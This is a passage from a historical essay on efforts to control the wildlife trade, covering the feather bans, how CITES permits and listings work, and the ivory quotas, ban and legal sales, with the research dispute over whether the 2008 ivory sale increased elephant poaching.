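Still, the campaigners probably mattered more than the sales figures suggest, because they spent decades pressing for the laws. Lord Salisbury, who spoke for the government in 1928, had no doubt that Parliament and the reformers had largely caused the change in fashion, but he offered no evidence. Another explanation is that hairstyles changed. The huge hats of the 1900s sat on long hair, piled up and held with pins. After the war many women cut their hair short and wore small, close-fitting hats, which had much less room for plumes.

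Ostrich feathers help separate the two explanations. They were legal in both countries, and campaigners approved of them. If the bans alone had ended the trade, women who still wanted feathers should have bought more ostrich. In 1914 one supporter of the British bill predicted they would, and said that South African ostrich farmers wanted the bill to pass.

Instead, ostrich prices fell. An opponent of the bill told the Commons in March 1914 that they had dropped 30 per cent since the American ban. He was arguing that the ban had not helped farmers, so his figure needs some caution, but the market did collapse that year and ruined many of them. In 1928 Lord Arnold was still arguing that a ban on selling smuggled plumes would encourage ostrich farming.

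The crash suggests that the fashion for feathers was fading whether or not they were legal, but a glut could also have lowered prices even if demand was steady. Farmers had greatly expanded production. South Africa exported about £1 million of ostrich feathers a year in the mid-1880s, whereas Britain alone imported £2.5 million worth in 1913. The crash also does not prove that the laws were irrelevant, because the campaigns and bans may have put some women off feathers of every kind. Short hair does not explain the crash well, since it became common only after the war.

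The laws mattered most where some demand remained. American dealers cut their prices when Congress strengthened the ban in 1922, which a change in taste alone would not explain. Thirty years later, long after the fashion of the 1900s had ended, some American importers were still filing false affidavits to bring in wild feathers for hats. The import ban was still keeping out feathers that milliners would have bought.

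### The egrets' recovery

The great egret and the snowy egret recovered in the United States during the twentieth century and are widespread again. It is hard to tell which change caused the recovery. Between 1913 and 1922 the federal government restricted hunting, banned feather imports and then made the import ban easier to enforce. Demand for plumes was falling in the same years, and the Audubon societies had been guarding some colonies since before 1913.

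Thousands of snowy egrets were still nesting in Edward McIlhenny's colony in Louisiana in 1912, before the federal import ban and while London dealers were still selling plumes in large quantities. Egrets could evidently thrive while plumes were profitable if somebody kept the hunters away. Few colonies had such an owner, though, and those in Venezuela had little protection from their own government and none from American hunting laws. Venezuelan egrets therefore depended far more on foreign buyers losing interest in the feathers or access to them.

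## The wildlife trade treaty, 1963 to 1985: lists and permits

Each feather ban applied in only one country, so bird skins exported illegally from India could be sold openly in London. European governments had twice tried to set joint rules for African wildlife. The first treaty, signed in 1900, could not take effect until every signatory ratified it, and not all of them did. The second came into force in 1936 with export licences and import restrictions for some products. It had no secretariat or decision-making body, and few countries joined, according to IUCN's *Trade Measures in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2000).

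The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) brings together governments and conservation groups. At its assembly in Nairobi in September 1963, members resolved that illegal export "would be much less frequent" if other countries banned the imports, and they called for a treaty covering export, transit and import (IUCN 2022). In 1908, Lord Avebury had made a similar argument about the London feather sales.

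A country that closed its market alone also risked losing the business to its neighbours, as opponents of the British plumage bill had complained. In 1969 the US Congress provided for a list of animals threatened with extinction worldwide and banned their import, except for science or breeding. The same law required the government to seek a binding treaty and to encourage similar laws abroad.

IUCN circulated a first draft in 1964 and three more by 1971. Reeve, in *Primary Rules*, counts comments from 39 governments and 18 non-governmental organisations. The final conference opened in Washington on 12 February 1973. IUCN put attendance at 80 countries in a later account and at 88 in its 2000 report. Delegates had an American text based on IUCN's latest draft and alternative proposals from Kenya and other African countries. They adopted CITES on 3 March, and it came into force on 1 July 1975.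 By 1980 it had 59 members, according to the European Commission (1980).

### Three lists and two authorities

The treaty, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora* (1973), has three lists. Appendix I covers species threatened with extinction that trade affects or may affect. Appendix II covers species that could become threatened with extinction unless governments regulate the trade. It also covers look-alikes, which may be common but could be confused with a species at risk by a customs officer.

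Members vote on changes to these two lists, but any country can add a species that it protects at home to Appendix III without a vote, to get other members' help in controlling exports. Ghana did this for the sacred ibis.

The lists cover live and dead animals and plants, and any "readily recognizable" part of a listed animal. The treaty can also treat a single population as a species, so members can ban trade in an animal from one country and allow it from another.

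Each member appoints a management authority, which issues permits, and a scientific authority, which advises it. The scientific authority also makes the non-detriment finding, which the treaty requires before any export of an Appendix I or II specimen. No international body of scientists has to approve the finding, and the treaty neither defines detriment nor prescribes a method.

To judge whether exports will shrink a population, the authority needs to estimate its size, its growth and all the other killing, including the illegal part. Suppose a population of 100,000 lizards would grow by 10 per cent in a year without hunting. Hunters can then take about 10,000 without shrinking it. If people kill 3,000 for local use, exporting another 6,000 does no harm. If local hunters and smugglers take 8,000, the same exports leave the population 4,000 smaller.

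The treaty also sets a higher standard than survival. The scientific authority must monitor exports of Appendix II species and recommend limits when needed to keep each species at a level "consistent with its role in the ecosystems" where it lives.

### Lizard skins under Appendix II

Imagine a consignment of 1,000 monitor lizard skins going from Indonesia to Japan. Both countries were large traders in the 1980s, and Indonesia's recorded net exports of reptile skins reached about 3 million in 1986, according to *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures* (Andrew 1997), a study for the OECD.

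1. Hunters trap the lizards and sell the skins to a dealer, who sells them to an exporter. The treaty does not require an official to see any of this. The exporter takes the dealer's word for where the skins came from.
2. The exporter applies to the Indonesian management authority for a permit. An inspector can count the skins, but a skin does not show in which district or season the animal died. The authority takes the exporter's word for that.
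3. The scientific authority advises that the export will not harm the species. If it has no population counts, this is an educated guess, and every official further along takes its word.
4. The management authority must be "satisfied" that nobody broke Indonesia's wildlife laws to obtain the skins. The treaty sets no standard of proof, so this check may rest on the exporter's statement too. It also means little if the country's laws are weak.
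5. The authority issues a permit with its name and a control number, valid for one consignment and for six months. Unless customs officers at the port open the crates, they take the exporter's word that the contents match.
6. The skins can pass through Singapore without further permits while they stay under customs control. If a trader there imports them and sells them on, Singapore's authority issues a re-export certificate once it is satisfied that they came in lawfully. It does not repeat the non-detriment finding. Japan then has to take Singapore's word about the Indonesian permit.
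7. Japanese customs officers ask for the export permit or re-export certificate. The treaty does not require an import permit for Appendix II species, though Andrew notes that most OECD countries demand one. The Japanese authority cancels the permit and keeps it, so that nobody can use it twice. It takes the foreign authority's word for everything the permit certifies.

Permits may themselves be forged or altered. In November 1991 the CITES secretariat learned that people in Thailand were forging Malaysian permits, many of which other member countries had already accepted. The following year it emerged that companies in Tanzania were altering genuine permits or using forged ones, mostly to export reptiles.

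### A chimpanzee under Appendix I

A European zoo that wants a wild chimpanzee from West Africa must first apply for an import permit in its own country. That country's scientific authority must advise that the purpose of the import will not harm the species, and must be satisfied that the zoo can house the animal. The management authority must be satisfied that the animal's use will not be "primarily commercial". Officials can inspect the cages, but they mostly have to rely on what the zoo tells them about its plans.

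The exporting country may issue its permit only after the import permit has been granted. It makes its own non-detriment finding and checks that the capture was lawful and the travel arrangements are humane, though it may have only the dealer's word about the capture. On arrival, customs officers need to see both permits. The treaty does not require anyone to check a year later whether the chimpanzee is still at the zoo.

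This is a stronger control than the one on lizard skins because either government can stop the shipment, even if an official at the other end is careless or corrupt. But it works only if officials follow the sequence. Andrew reports that members have issued export permits for Appendix I species before any import permit existed, approved wild specimens for commercial sale, and issued permits retroactively.

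### The annual reports

Every member must keep records of its trade in listed species and send the secretariat a summary each year. In principle, members' reports can be checked against each other after the trade has taken place. If Indonesia reports sending 1,000 skins to Japan and Japan reports receiving 3,000, someone should ask about the other 2,000.

In practice the records have rarely matched. Andrew found that records of crocodilian exports and imports matched exactly in fewer than 10 per cent of cases in 1981 and almost 40 per cent in 1991. For plants, only 12.9 per cent matched in 1991. Between 1986 and 1991, no more than 40 per cent of members sent their reports on time.

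IUCN attributes many mismatches to systematic errors, so a mismatch does not prove smuggling. For instance, if a trader obtained a permit but never used it, one country's report could show an export that is missing from the other's. Because there are so many of these errors, the mismatches caused by smuggling are hard to find. Still, the reports have produced the most comprehensive database on the international wildlife trade, and officials and researchers had nothing comparable before 1975.

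### What the treaty leaves out

Several of the gaps were deliberate. A specimen acquired before the treaty applied to it needs only a certificate to that effect. This exemption spared people who had bought lawfully, much as the British plumage Act had spared dealers' old stock, but it made an early acquisition date valuable. Some authorities have issued these certificates without recording any date or country of origin.

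Captive breeding is a larger exception. If a breeder raises an Appendix I animal for commercial purposes, the treaty treats it as an Appendix II specimen, and its owner can sell it abroad. For other captive-bred animals, a certificate from the exporting country can replace the usual permits. The exception makes sense for a falcon hatched in captivity, but it also gives someone who traps a wild falcon a reason to claim that it was captive-bred, as later traders did. The treaty also has smaller exemptions for personal belongings, museum specimens and travelling circuses.

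Members can also opt out of individual listings by entering a reservation on a species when they join, or within 90 days after a meeting that changes the lists. The other members then treat that country as a non-member for trade in the species. Japan and Norway have both entered reservations on whales, so the treaty does not stop them from trading with each other in the whale species both have reserved. Switzerland, which keeps the treaty's official documents, had the most reservations on Appendix II species in 1997.

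Andrew regards reservations on Appendix II species as mostly statements of principle, because trade in those species is allowed with a permit anyway. On an Appendix I species, a reservation can reopen a commercial trade that the listing had closed. According to IUCN, members have since recommended that a country with such a reservation at least apply the Appendix II rules.

Trade with non-members was a serious problem while many countries remained outside the treaty. Members could accept "comparable documentation" from a non-member's government, which might have no scientific authority and no duty to report. Traders in Appendix I species therefore sent goods through non-member countries. In response, members tightened the conditions for this trade, and in 1992 they agreed to limit Appendix I trade with non-members to special cases that benefit conservation. This gave exporting countries another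 reason to join.

The widest gap is domestic sales. The treaty defines trade as export, re-export, import and "introduction from the sea", which means landing specimens taken in international waters. Members may restrict domestic sales as strictly as they like but have no general duty to restrict them. People in various countries can still legally buy and sell some Appendix I species domestically (Challender, 't Sas-Rolfes and colleagues, 2025, *A theory of change to improve conservation outcomes through CITES*). For the vast majority of species, domestic trade also uses far more wildlife than international trade does, so even a perfect permit system would not affect most of the killing.

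### Suspending a member's trade

The treaty gives the secretariat few powers over a government that ignores the rules. The secretariat can tell a member that trade is harming a species or that the rules are not working in that country. The member is supposed to reply and may agree to an inquiry. The next conference can then make recommendations.

Members found a stronger tool in the article that lets each country adopt stricter rules than the treaty's. Under that article, any member may refuse another's wildlife. If the Standing Committee, a smaller group of members that meets between conferences, recommends that all members refuse a country's wildlife at once, that country loses most of its lawful export market. The committee discussed the United Arab Emirates in 1985, and a CITES secretariat paper for the 1987 conference listed the Emirates first among four countries with serious general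 problems. Since 1985, members have used trade suspensions against at least 43 countries, including some outside the treaty.

In one well-documented case, smugglers in the 1980s brought crocodilians, primates, birds and plants into Thailand and re-exported them to the rest of the world. Thailand lacked an effective law or proper border controls, and its management authority repeatedly gave exporters blank CITES permits. In 1991 the Standing Committee recommended that members stop all trade in listed species with Thailand, and it lifted the recommendation a year later.

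The trade figures Andrew collected show mixed results. Thailand's net exports of reptile skins fell from about 1,038,000 in 1990 to 294,000 in 1991 and 8,000 in 1992, and they stayed low afterwards. But they had also been fairly low in 1988 and 1989, so the suspension may not explain the whole fall. Orchid exports hardly fell, at about 8 million plants in 1990, 10 million in 1991 and 9 million in 1992, which suggests that many importing countries kept accepting them.

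Richer countries have faced suspensions too. In 1992 the committee recommended one against Italy, citing inadequate laws, too few customs inspections and improper permits. It did not fully lift the suspension until 1995.

Two regular reviews now identify countries that may need this pressure. The first examines national laws. *International environmental agreements and imperfect enforcement* (Heid and Márquez-Ramos, 2023) lists its four tests: whether the country has appointed both authorities, prohibits trade that violates the treaty, punishes such trade, and confiscates the goods. In 1993 about 85 per cent of members had inadequate laws. By 2023, 60 per cent passed all four tests.

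That is a real improvement, but the grades may be too high. Challender and colleagues also cite a 2021 analysis by Wyatt, who found that 42 per cent of members had laws that did not prohibit violations of the treaty and another 25 per cent had laws that prohibited them only in part. Wyatt's findings and the grades can hardly both be right unless the reviewers read the same laws very differently.

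The other review covers Appendix II species traded in large numbers. A committee of experts can recommend an export quota or a population survey, and a country that does nothing may face a trade suspension for that species alone. Sixteen countries faced such suspensions in 1993, and nine of them had at least some lifted by February 1996. Kachelriess, Cremers and Wright (2021), in *Trading experiences*, credit the process with bringing Caribbean countries together to coordinate quotas for the queen conch, an overfished sea snail. They add that some major exporters of marine species have cheated by announcing export bans they had no intention of enforcing.

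The legal basis for suspensions is also weak. The members' compliance guidelines are not binding, and former secretariat staff told Voigt and Scanlon that Switzerland often questioned the legal basis for sanctions. A government that objects can leave the treaty with a year's notice.

### Nearly every country, but too few staff

Heid and Márquez-Ramos note that CITES now has more member countries than the World Trade Organization, which has 164. Supporters treat this reach as the treaty's main strength. It does answer the old objection about Paris, since a trader turned away by one member has few lawful markets left, and it also makes suspensions costly.

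But joining the treaty does not give a government the means to carry it out. At the Nairobi assembly in 1963, Kenya's leaders pledged to conserve the country's wildlife but said they could not provide the specialist staff and money without help. The treaty they later helped to shape has no funding mechanism for poorer members. Between late 1994 and late 1996, its trust fund received $4 million in donations for surveys, training, enforcement and committee work, or roughly $15,000 per member a year. Individual governments gave additional money directly.

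The shortages have lasted. Challender and colleagues found in reports from 66 members that 67 per cent had at least one CITES authority without enough money to function effectively. The same share lacked staff, and 56 per cent lacked skills. Few members can make robust non-detriment findings. In a survey of 197 people in Nigeria, including hunters, law enforcement officers and protected-area staff, 42 per cent did not know that their country belonged to CITES.

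The critics have the better case on Appendix II, which covers most listed species. Wide membership means that traders need a permit almost everywhere, but it doesn't ensure that the permit is based on sound evidence. If a scientific authority approves lizard exports without ever having counted the lizards, even a genuine permit gives the importing country little evidence that the trade is sustainable. Heid and Márquez-Ramos found that populations of listed species grew almost exclusively in countries with strong enforcement, which also suggests that membership alone does little.

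Listing itself matters more for species on Appendix I. Officials are supposed to refuse commercial trade in wild specimens of these species whatever they know about the population, so a lack of data does less damage. Under Appendix II, an authority that knows nothing about a species is supposed to withhold the permit, but exporters want an answer and the government may want the revenue. Officials can easily end up treating missing data as evidence that the trade is harmless.

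## Ivory, 1976 to 2016: quotas, a ban and two legal sales

Ghana listed the African elephant on Appendix III in 1976, and the species moved to Appendix II a year later, according to Conservation Action Trust's *CITES elephant trophy hunting quotas 2017*. Exporters then needed permits for tusks, but elephant numbers kept falling. Animal People's *CITES beating leaves animal protection groups to regroup* (1997) reports a drop from about 1.3 million around 1980 to 600,000 a decade later.

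CITES members tried export quotas in 1985 and a ban in 1989. They then made two exceptions to the ban, letting southern African governments sell stored ivory to Japan in 1999 and to China and Japan in 2008. Researchers still disagree about whether the second sale led poachers to kill more elephants.

### Quotas and numbered tusks

In the early 1980s, ivory traders responded to each new control by changing routes, an effect known as displacement. Sudan banned raw ivory exports at the end of 1983, and Belgium joined the treaty weeks later. Much of the trade then moved to Burundi, which has no wild elephants. From there ivory went to Japan, where officials rarely checked the certificates of origin. In April 1985, Japan began to require a valid export permit from the country of origin, and its imports fell from 235 tonnes in the first half of that year to 70 tonnes in the second. Tusks then piled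 up in Burundi, the United Arab Emirates, Macau and Singapore. John Caldwell, a trade analyst in Cambridge, traced these movements in an annex to CITES's *Secretariat Report on Operation of the Quota System* (1987).

Twenty-four African members proposed a stricter system in June 1984, and the CITES conference adopted it the next year. Each country with elephants would tell the secretariat by 1 December how many tusks it planned to export the following year. If it sent no figure, its quota was zero. No outside body had to approve the number. Under the draft resolution in CITES's *Trade in Ivory from African Elephants* (1985), importers would regard any permit from a member with a quota as consistent with elephant conservation.

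Every exported tusk needed its own mark. In an example from the CITES secretariat, KE 127/81/10.5 meant tusk number 127, marked in Kenya in 1981 and weighing 10.5 kilograms. Clerks typed the marks into a computer database, usually within a month of the permit's issue, and the computer compared them with all earlier shipments.

The database exposed at least one fraud. A Hong Kong trader applied for permits to send ivory to Macau using tusk numbers from an earlier shipment, and the authorities cancelled the permits. Most repeated numbers had more ordinary explanations. Officials in two South African provinces gave several hundred tusks the same number, and a Sudanese trader restarted the numbering at 1 on each of five permits.

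But the computer could only check tusks that somebody had declared. Countries set quotas totalling 93,133 tusks for 1986 and exported 41,482, which weighed 188.5 tonnes. Nearly three-quarters of these came from old stocks in Somalia and Sudan, while Tanzania, Zaire and Zimbabwe together used less than a tenth of their quotas. The secretariat estimated that at least another 300 tonnes left Africa illegally. Smugglers probably took at least as much ivory out of Tanzania and Zaire as those two countries' quotas allowed. The quotas therefore limited neither legal exports, which were far below them, nor smuggling.

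### Legal papers for poached ivory

The quota system also needed a rule for the ivory that traders already held outside Africa. The 1985 paper set out two options. Members could set a deadline after which only tusks marked in a country with elephants could cross borders, or they could let every country register and mark the stocks on its territory, then export them. The paper warned that the second option might create more opportunities for laundering.

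Members chose registration, with a deadline of 1 December 1986. Twelve countries and territories registered 118,884 tusks, almost three times the year's exports under the quotas. Singapore had 55,819 of them and Burundi 17,848. The CITES secretariat acknowledged that all of Burundi's registered ivory and most of Singapore's had left its countries of origin illegally. Once registered, a poached tusk received a mark with the country code of the place where it was stored, and its owner could export it with genuine papers.

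In the secretariat's defence, importing undocumented ivory had not been a crime in Burundi or Singapore, so their governments had no grounds to confiscate it. Members also knew that some of the stock was illegal. They accepted it so that nobody could later pass off newly poached tusks as old stock, though most delegates had not realised how large the stocks were. The offer also brought in governments that had stayed outside the system. Singapore joined the treaty on 30 November 1986, the day before the deadline.

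But the amnesty was generous, and traders had time to exploit it. Caldwell believed that at least 100 tonnes of Singapore's declared stock had recently arrived from Somalia, Burundi and Dubai. At his rough price of $100 a kilogram, the full 270 tonnes declared in Singapore were worth about $27 million. Smuggling through Burundi did not clearly stop either. Late in 1986, another 26 tonnes went from Burundi to Singapore without CITES papers.

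Traders could also launder tusks as carved ivory, because the rules for it were looser. Hong Kong did not require CITES papers for manufactured ivory. In 1989 two investigators visited workshops in Côte d'Ivoire, one of them posing as a buyer from England. Owners admitted importing raw material from the Central African Republic as "worked" ivory. In many cases the tusks had only been cut into small blocks, according to CITES's *Ivory Trade Studies* (1989).

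### The ban of 1989

African governments also sold ivory that they had confiscated from poachers, and it made up a significant part of some countries' quotas. Critics called the control system a conduit for illegal ivory. In *Strengthening of the Ivory Trade Control System* (1989), the CITES secretariat replied that, apart from rare frauds, all the ivory in the system had been exported with a valid permit. That was true, but a valid permit could cover poached ivory. In July 1989, Kenya decided to destroy 12 tonnes of its stored ivory.

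By then the United States and the European Community had decided to stop importing ivory. The CITES secretariat reported that Burundi offered 27.8 tonnes of confiscated tusks to selected buyers in June 1989 and received no bids.

Members considered two main proposals when they met in Lausanne in October. Several southern African states wanted to keep trading ivory through a single auction centre. A regional board would limit production, buyers would need approval, the ivory would carry security tags, and no cut or carved ivory would be exported. The secretariat thought this plan largely met its requirements, though it wanted more detail. The other proposal was to move the African elephant to Appendix I. A committee approved a Somali version of it by 76 votes to 11, with four abstentions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key U.N. Committee Votes for Global Ban on Trade in Ivory*. A panel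 of experts could later recommend that countries with healthy herds resume trading.

The ban took effect on 18 January 1990. Supporters pointed to the collapse in elephant numbers, and after the quota system they had little reason to trust another set of permits. A ban was also simpler to enforce, like India's export ban on feathers. Members refused to exempt existing stocks, including an estimated 670 tonnes in Hong Kong. Zambia and Zimbabwe entered reservations.

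Ivory prices and market activity then fell in almost every place that had data, according to Save the Elephants' *Can elephants survive a continued ivory trade ban*. Poaching slowed markedly for several years and many herds recovered, but poaching was rising again by the mid-1990s.

It is hard to say how much of the early improvement came from the ban, because nobody had yet collected poaching figures consistently across Africa. Demand was also weakening before the vote. In spring 1989, shops in Côte d'Ivoire were selling little ivory, partly because tourists worried about import controls at home. The Save the Elephants article explains that its author at first credited the ban but had doubts after studying the years around it.

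### The sales of 1999 and 2008

After 1990, African governments kept collecting ivory from elephants that died naturally or that officials shot for raiding crops, and they kept seizing it from smugglers. They had to guard this ivory but could not export it. African Wildlife Foundation's *Ivory Stocks Pile Up* describes the growing stockpiles as a source of pressure to reopen the trade, especially in countries short of money for conservation.

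In June 1997 members moved the elephants of Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe back to Appendix II and approved the sale of 59 tons of their ivory to Japan. The sale took place in 1999, after 18 months of work on safeguards. Because there was no baseline for poaching, nobody could measure the sale's effect on it. Members then set up the Monitoring the Illegal Killing of Elephants (MIKE) programme, whose field staff began recording elephant carcasses in 2002.

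The second sale took longer to arrange. CITES gave its first conditional approval in 2002, but only Japan qualified as a buyer. China set up an ivory registration and licensing system in 2004, and inspectors approved of it. The Standing Committee still rejected China as a buyer in 2005 because so much illegal ivory went there, and again in 2007 after a six-to-six vote. It accepted China as a buyer in July 2008.

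That autumn Botswana, Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe auctioned 62 tonnes of ivory to China and 45 tonnes to Japan. The buyers paid about $15 million, according to Save the Elephants' *Legal ivory sale drove dramatic increase in elephant poaching, study shows*. That is roughly $140 a kilogram.

The main safeguards were these:

- The ivory had to come from government stores, and CITES verified its legal origin.
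- Only the two approved countries could buy, and their governments controlled the resale of the new ivory at home.
- In China, any legal carving larger than a trinket needed an identity card with a photograph.
- Members agreed not to consider further sales from the four countries for nine years.

Supporters expected the legal ivory to lower prices and make poaching less profitable. In the standard economic model, some buyers switch to the legal product, the price of poached ivory falls, and poachers supply less of it:

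fall in poached ivory = Q × s ÷ (s + d)

Here Q is the amount of legal ivory sold, s is the percentage change in poached supply for each 1 per cent change in price, and d is the same measure for demand. If s and d are equal, selling 100 kilograms of legal ivory prevents the sale of 50 kilograms of poached ivory. If poachers hardly respond to price, s is close to zero and the legal sale has little effect on poaching.

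The sale was also fairly small. The 107 tonnes sold would have come from about 11,600 elephants, based on the average tusk weight in the 1986 exports (about 4.6 kilograms). Poachers killed about 20,000 elephants in 2015 alone.

### The jump in 2008

The most influential study of the sale is Hsiang and Sekar's *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity* (2016, revised 2019). It used MIKE data from 77 sites in 38 African and Asian countries between 2003 and 2013. Its measure was the share of illegally killed elephants among all the elephant carcasses that field staff found. A simple count of poached elephants would rise if a herd grew or rangers searched harder. The share largely avoids this problem, because in both cases field staff should also find more elephants that died naturally.

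Hsiang and Sekar compared each site with itself over time and gave every site equal weight. The average share of illegal killings was 0.34 before 2008 and 0.50 from 2008 on. Part of that increase was a sudden jump of 0.13 in 2008 (standard error 0.05). The trend also looked steeper after the sale, but that change was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

The 66 per cent figure comes from converting the poached share of carcasses into numbers of elephants. In 2007 the average site had 13.6 carcasses of elephants that had died naturally or been killed legally, so a poached share of 0.34 implies seven poached elephants. In 2008 there were 13.1 such carcasses, so a share of 0.47 implies 11.6 poached elephants, or 66 per cent more. Modelling the number of illegal carcasses directly gave increases of roughly 45 to 50 per cent.

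Hsiang and Sekar then looked for a similar rise in smuggling. Before the sale, customs and police in African countries made an average of 4.8 ivory seizures per country each year. They estimate that this average was 3.4 higher from 2009, an increase of 71 per cent. They expected a delay because tusks take months to reach a port. This evidence is weaker because officers also seize more when they search more, and Hsiang and Sekar use it only to support the poaching result.

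They propose two ways in which a legal sale could increase poaching. First, it could make smuggled ivory easier to hide. Some Chinese dealers sold legal carvings but kept the identity cards, which they used for carvings made from smuggled tusks. Many carvings looked alike in the cards' tiny photographs, and the cards acquired a market value. Second, a legal sale could increase demand. Legal ivory in shops could reduce the stigma of buying it or confuse customers about what was allowed, and Chinese state television presented ivory as a good investment. Because ivory lasts for decades, both effects could continue long after the sale.

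### Objections and replies

CITES's technical advisers on elephant monitoring rejected the study in *A statement from the MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group* (2016). Their main objection was that it weighted all sites equally, when they wanted sites with more carcasses to count for more. If rangers find two carcasses at one site and 200 at another, a different verdict on whether one elephant was killed illegally changes the illegal share by 0.5 at the first site but only 0.005 at the second. In the advisers' own analysis, the illegal share rose steadily from 2006 to 2011, apart from a dip in 2009, with no jump in 2008.

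They also argued that, if there was a jump, other events could explain it. The financial crisis began around the same time, shipping costs fell, and trade in gold and other luxury goods showed similar trends. Poachers were also killing more rhinos, although there had been no legal sale of rhino horn.

Hsiang and Sekar answered in *Evidence should be used in global management of endangered species*. They weighted each site by its average number of carcasses over the whole period and found a jump of 0.128, compared with 0.129 without weights. They rejected weighting by each year's count because years with more poaching produce more carcasses and would count for more.

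They also argued against the other proposed causes. Shipping costs were unusually high for much of 2008 and fell too late to explain the jump. Chinese sales of gold, jewellery and diamonds did not rise sharply that year. Rhino poaching did not rise sharply until 2009 in Kenya and 2010 in South Africa. They added that they had never called the sale the only cause of the rise in poaching.

The World Bank economist Quy-Toan Do and two colleagues, Levchenko and Ma, then reanalysed the data in *To trade or not to trade elephant ivory* and found the 2008 jump only at sites with few carcasses. Seven large sites accounted for more than half of all illegal carcasses, and the large sites showed only a steady rise. Reclassifying just seven carcasses at the smallest sites made the jump statistically insignificant. The team suspected that better training had led rangers to identify more deaths as poaching.

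Hsiang and Sekar replied that this reanalysis contained statistical and coding errors, and that their result held at large sites once they corrected those errors. The World Bank's *Weekly links September 30* quotes their reply. Do's team answered, and the two sides did not agree.

### What remains uncertain

The timing is a problem for Hsiang and Sekar's argument that the decisive news was China's approval in July 2008. Their data are annual, and if poaching stayed at its old rate until the end of June, it would have had to rise by about 130 per cent in the second half of the year to produce a 66 per cent increase overall. That could have happened, and a favourable CITES report on China in March may have led some traders to expect the approval. But the legal ivory did not reach Asia until 2009, so it could not have hidden smuggled tusks or tempted new buyers in 2008. Any effect that year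 must have come from traders' expectations. Monthly figures would help show when poaching rose. Hsiang and Sekar asked for them several times, but CITES's agreements with the countries that collect the data did not allow their release.

Prices raise another doubt. Do, Levchenko and Ma examined 4,873 raw ivory prices from a dataset that TRAFFIC, a wildlife trade monitoring group, had compiled for the World Bank. They found no marked change in 2008 in either Africa or China. Hsiang and Sekar argue that steady prices prove little, because larger demand pushes them up while easier smuggling pushes them down. This argument is stronger for China than for Africa. In Africa, where the tusks come from, either change should have raised prices, because traders would have competed harder to buy them.

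A later estimate makes both theories harder to believe. In *The Price Elasticity of African Elephant Poaching*, Do, Levchenko and colleagues (2021) estimated that a 10 per cent rise in price increases the supply of illegal ivory by only about 4 per cent. At that rate, prices would have to reach about three and a half times their earlier level to produce 66 per cent more poaching. Legal ivory would also have prevented little poaching. If a 1 per cent rise in price cut demand by 1 per cent, each 100 kilograms sold legally would have reduced the poached supply by about 29 kilograms.

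The evidence that the sale failed to reduce poaching is stronger than the evidence that it caused the surge. Both sides found more poaching after 2008 than before. Even faustusnotes' *A statistically robust method for analyzing illegal elephant poaching* (2016), a blog analysis that the CITES advisers cited against Hsiang and Sekar, put the illegal share at 0.43 before the sale and 0.54 after it. Supporters can still argue that poaching would have risen further without the sale, because there is only one world ivory market and researchers have no market unaffected by the sale to compare it with.

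Some conservation scientists also object to treating the question as purely statistical. Possingham, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) disputed the claim that the evidence for ivory bans was unequivocal, and said the debate neglected people in countries with elephants.

CITES members have not approved another sale. In August 2019, after China had closed its domestic ivory market, they rejected a new proposal to sell stockpiles, according to Mongabay's *Bid to allow sale of ivory stockpiles rejected at wildlife trade summit* (2019). They also voted 67 to 51 against a proposal from Kenya and nine other countries to put every elephant population on Appendix I.

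## Choosing which species to list, 1976 to 2026

The permit system applies only to species on the CITES lists, and member governments vote on those lists at a conference every two to three years. The first conference, in Bern in November 1976, set criteria for choosing species. At the most recent one, in Samarkand in late 2025, members added 77 species. Their choices depend partly on biology and partly on who sponsors a proposal and who would lose money from it. Because the process is slow and public, traders have time to act before a ban begins.

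### From proposal to listing

Only a member government can propose adding a species to Appendix I or II, moving it between them or removing it. It must send its proposal to the secretariat at least 150 days before the conference. The proposer is usually a country where the species lives, but its officials may not have written the text. Challender, Cremona and colleagues (2023) explain in *Identifying species likely threatened by international trade on the IUCN Red List* that some governments lack the scientific expertise and work with conservation groups. Other groups draft a proposal themselves, then look for a government willing to submit it. Famous animals tend to attract more support for restrictions.

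The treaty reserves Appendix I for species "threatened with extinction" but does not define the phrase. The 1976 criteria called for evidence about both population and trade, but a government could add a species with fairly weak evidence. Population surveys were best, but reports of habitat destruction or heavy trade could be enough. Removing a species was much harder, because it took a proper survey showing that the species had recovered and an analysis of the potential trade. Southern African governments, which had lost their ivory trade in the 1989 vote, pressed for new criteria in 1992, and members adopted them in 1994.

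Under the newer criteria, which members have since revised, a species qualifies for Appendix I if trade affects it or may affect it and it has a small population, a small range or a marked decline. A species with a small population or range must also show some further sign of vulnerability. The current guidelines suggest that a small population means at most 5,000 individuals for some slow-breeding species. They treat a fall of half or more within ten years or three generations, whichever is longer, as a marked recent decline. For Appendix II, the proposer must show that without a listing the species would soon qualify for Appendix I, or that harvesting could reduce it to a dangerous level.

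The treaty is still biased towards protection. Morton and colleagues date its use of the precautionary principle to 1994. Under this principle, members should restrict harmful trade even when scientists are unsure how much harm it does. A species also normally has to spend time on Appendix II before it can leave the lists.

Before the vote, the secretariat and IUCN each publish an assessment of every proposal, and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization does the same for proposals on commercially fished species. Members can ignore this advice. If they can't reach a consensus, a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. A listing normally takes effect 90 days after the conference.

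### Listing by resemblance

Appendix II also covers look-alikes, such as the many orchids that are hard to tell apart when not in flower. The test is whether customs officers could distinguish the goods in their traded form. For example, two sharks that look different in the sea may have very similar dried fins.

Members often deal with this by listing a whole genus or family. The orchid family has about 28,000 species, roughly two-thirds of all species on the CITES lists. In Samarkand, members put the great-billed seed-finch, a South American songbird, on Appendix I and five similar finches on Appendix II.

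This makes a customs officer's job easier, but people who trade in the common species then need permits too, and the exporting country has to make non-detriment findings for animals that may be in no danger. Members do not always accept the added burden. In Samarkand, Mexico proposed listing two rattlesnake species together with all their relatives in two genera, and lost by 66 votes to 46.

Britain asked the same conference for a study of how members should apply the resemblance rule. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 November* (2025) records 79 votes for an amended version and 40 against. The proposal failed with 66.4 per cent in favour, and one more vote in favour would have carried it.

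### Years of waiting

In *Long delays in banning trade in threatened species* (2019), economist Eyal Frank and conservation scientist David Wilcove measured how long CITES members take to act on a scientific warning. They took 958 species that IUCN's Red List, the standard inventory of extinction risk, identified as endangered by international trade, and checked whether and when CITES had listed each one.

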